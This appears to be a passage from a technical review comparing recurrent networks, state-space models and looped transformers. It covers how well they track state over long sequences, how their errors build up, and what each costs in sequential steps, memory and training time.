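The linear networks often stayed accurate well beyond the training length, but usually not up to a length of 1,000. This is consistent with the dense state-space model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, which was accurate at twice its training length, though on much shorter sequences. The Linear RNN's results show that a dense matrix isn't enough if the input can't change it. On permutations, the Token-gated RNN reached 1,000 in its best run but averaged 467 over three runs, while the tanh network reached 1,000 every time. Parity is an easy test because an error only alternates in sign and the two states are far apart.

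Chung and colleagues also measured the build-up directly, by dividing the spread of hidden vectors that represent the same state by the distance between the two closest states. In linear networks on the three-object task, the time at which this ratio passed 1/2 predicted how long the networks stayed accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The typical ratio was close to 1 at the longest length the networks could handle.

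When Chung and colleagues added noise to the hidden state, the tanh network reduced it by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The Mamba models also reduced it, but by shrinking the whole state, which also brings different states closer together. In the Token-gated RNN, the noise grew enormously, but the network remained accurate for hundreds of steps because the distances between its states grew too.

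Only some nonlinear functions correct errors. Replacing tanh with ReLU also worked up to length 1,000, but rescaling the whole vector to a standard size did not, because rescaling doesn't pull each state back towards its own correct value.

### What each method costs

Transformers and recurrent networks differ in memory use as well as in the number of sequential steps. Attention must store a key vector and a value vector for every earlier position in each layer, so a transformer's memory use grows with the length of the input. A recurrent network can discard each symbol once it has updated its state.

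| Method | Sequential steps to read T symbols | Parallel across positions in training? | Memory while generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with L layers | L | yes | keys and values for all T positions |
| Linear recurrent network with an associative scan | about log T per layer | yes | one fixed-size state per layer |
| L-layer block looped K times | K × L | yes, within each loop | keys and values for all T positions, for each loop unless loops share them |
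| Nonlinear recurrent network | T | no, only across separate sequences | one fixed-size state per layer |

The memory advantage of recurrence mostly disappears in training, because a nonlinear recurrent network must store the results of all T updates or recompute them to adjust its weights. The model in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* also loses part of the advantage at inference, because its decoder attends to the encoder's output for every earlier token.

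The computation needed to loop once per symbol grows quickly with input length. For an input of T symbols, each attention layer compares about T² pairs of positions, so T loops make about T³ comparisons per layer. For 1,000 symbols, that is a billion comparisons per layer of the looped block, compared with a million in an ordinary transformer layer. A recurrent network without attention needs only 1,000 updates for the same input, and it takes no more sequential steps than the looped model.

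On short sequences, training time doesn't closely follow the number of sequential steps. In the ball-swapping study, the small looped model took about 0.8 hours on one graphics card, the twelve-layer transformer 1.0 hours, and the larger looped model an estimated 2.0 hours. The larger looped model took twice as long as the transformer because it loops a four-layer block six times on average, which amounts to 24 layers of computation. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, a tanh network took less than a minute to train on average, while one of the linear models took about two hours, even though a scan can combine its updates in parallel. The sequences had at most 60 symbols, so parallel processing could save little time. The time recurrence adds matters much more when a model trains on billions of long texts.

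Several proposals would use recurrence only where it is needed. Mozer and colleagues suggest training a language model in parallel first and adding recurrence later, or updating the state once per sentence instead of once per token. The *Recurrent Looped Transformer* uses the same weights whatever the interval between updates, so training could begin with long intervals and finish with an update at every token. Its experiments trained a model from scratch for each interval and did not test such a schedule.

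Another approach keeps the nonlinear update but avoids computing the states one after another. It starts with a guess for all the states, replaces the update with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the linear version with a scan, and repeats until the states stop changing. Merrill and colleagues cite work showing that this method takes time proportional to (log T)² when the network's behaviour is predictable.
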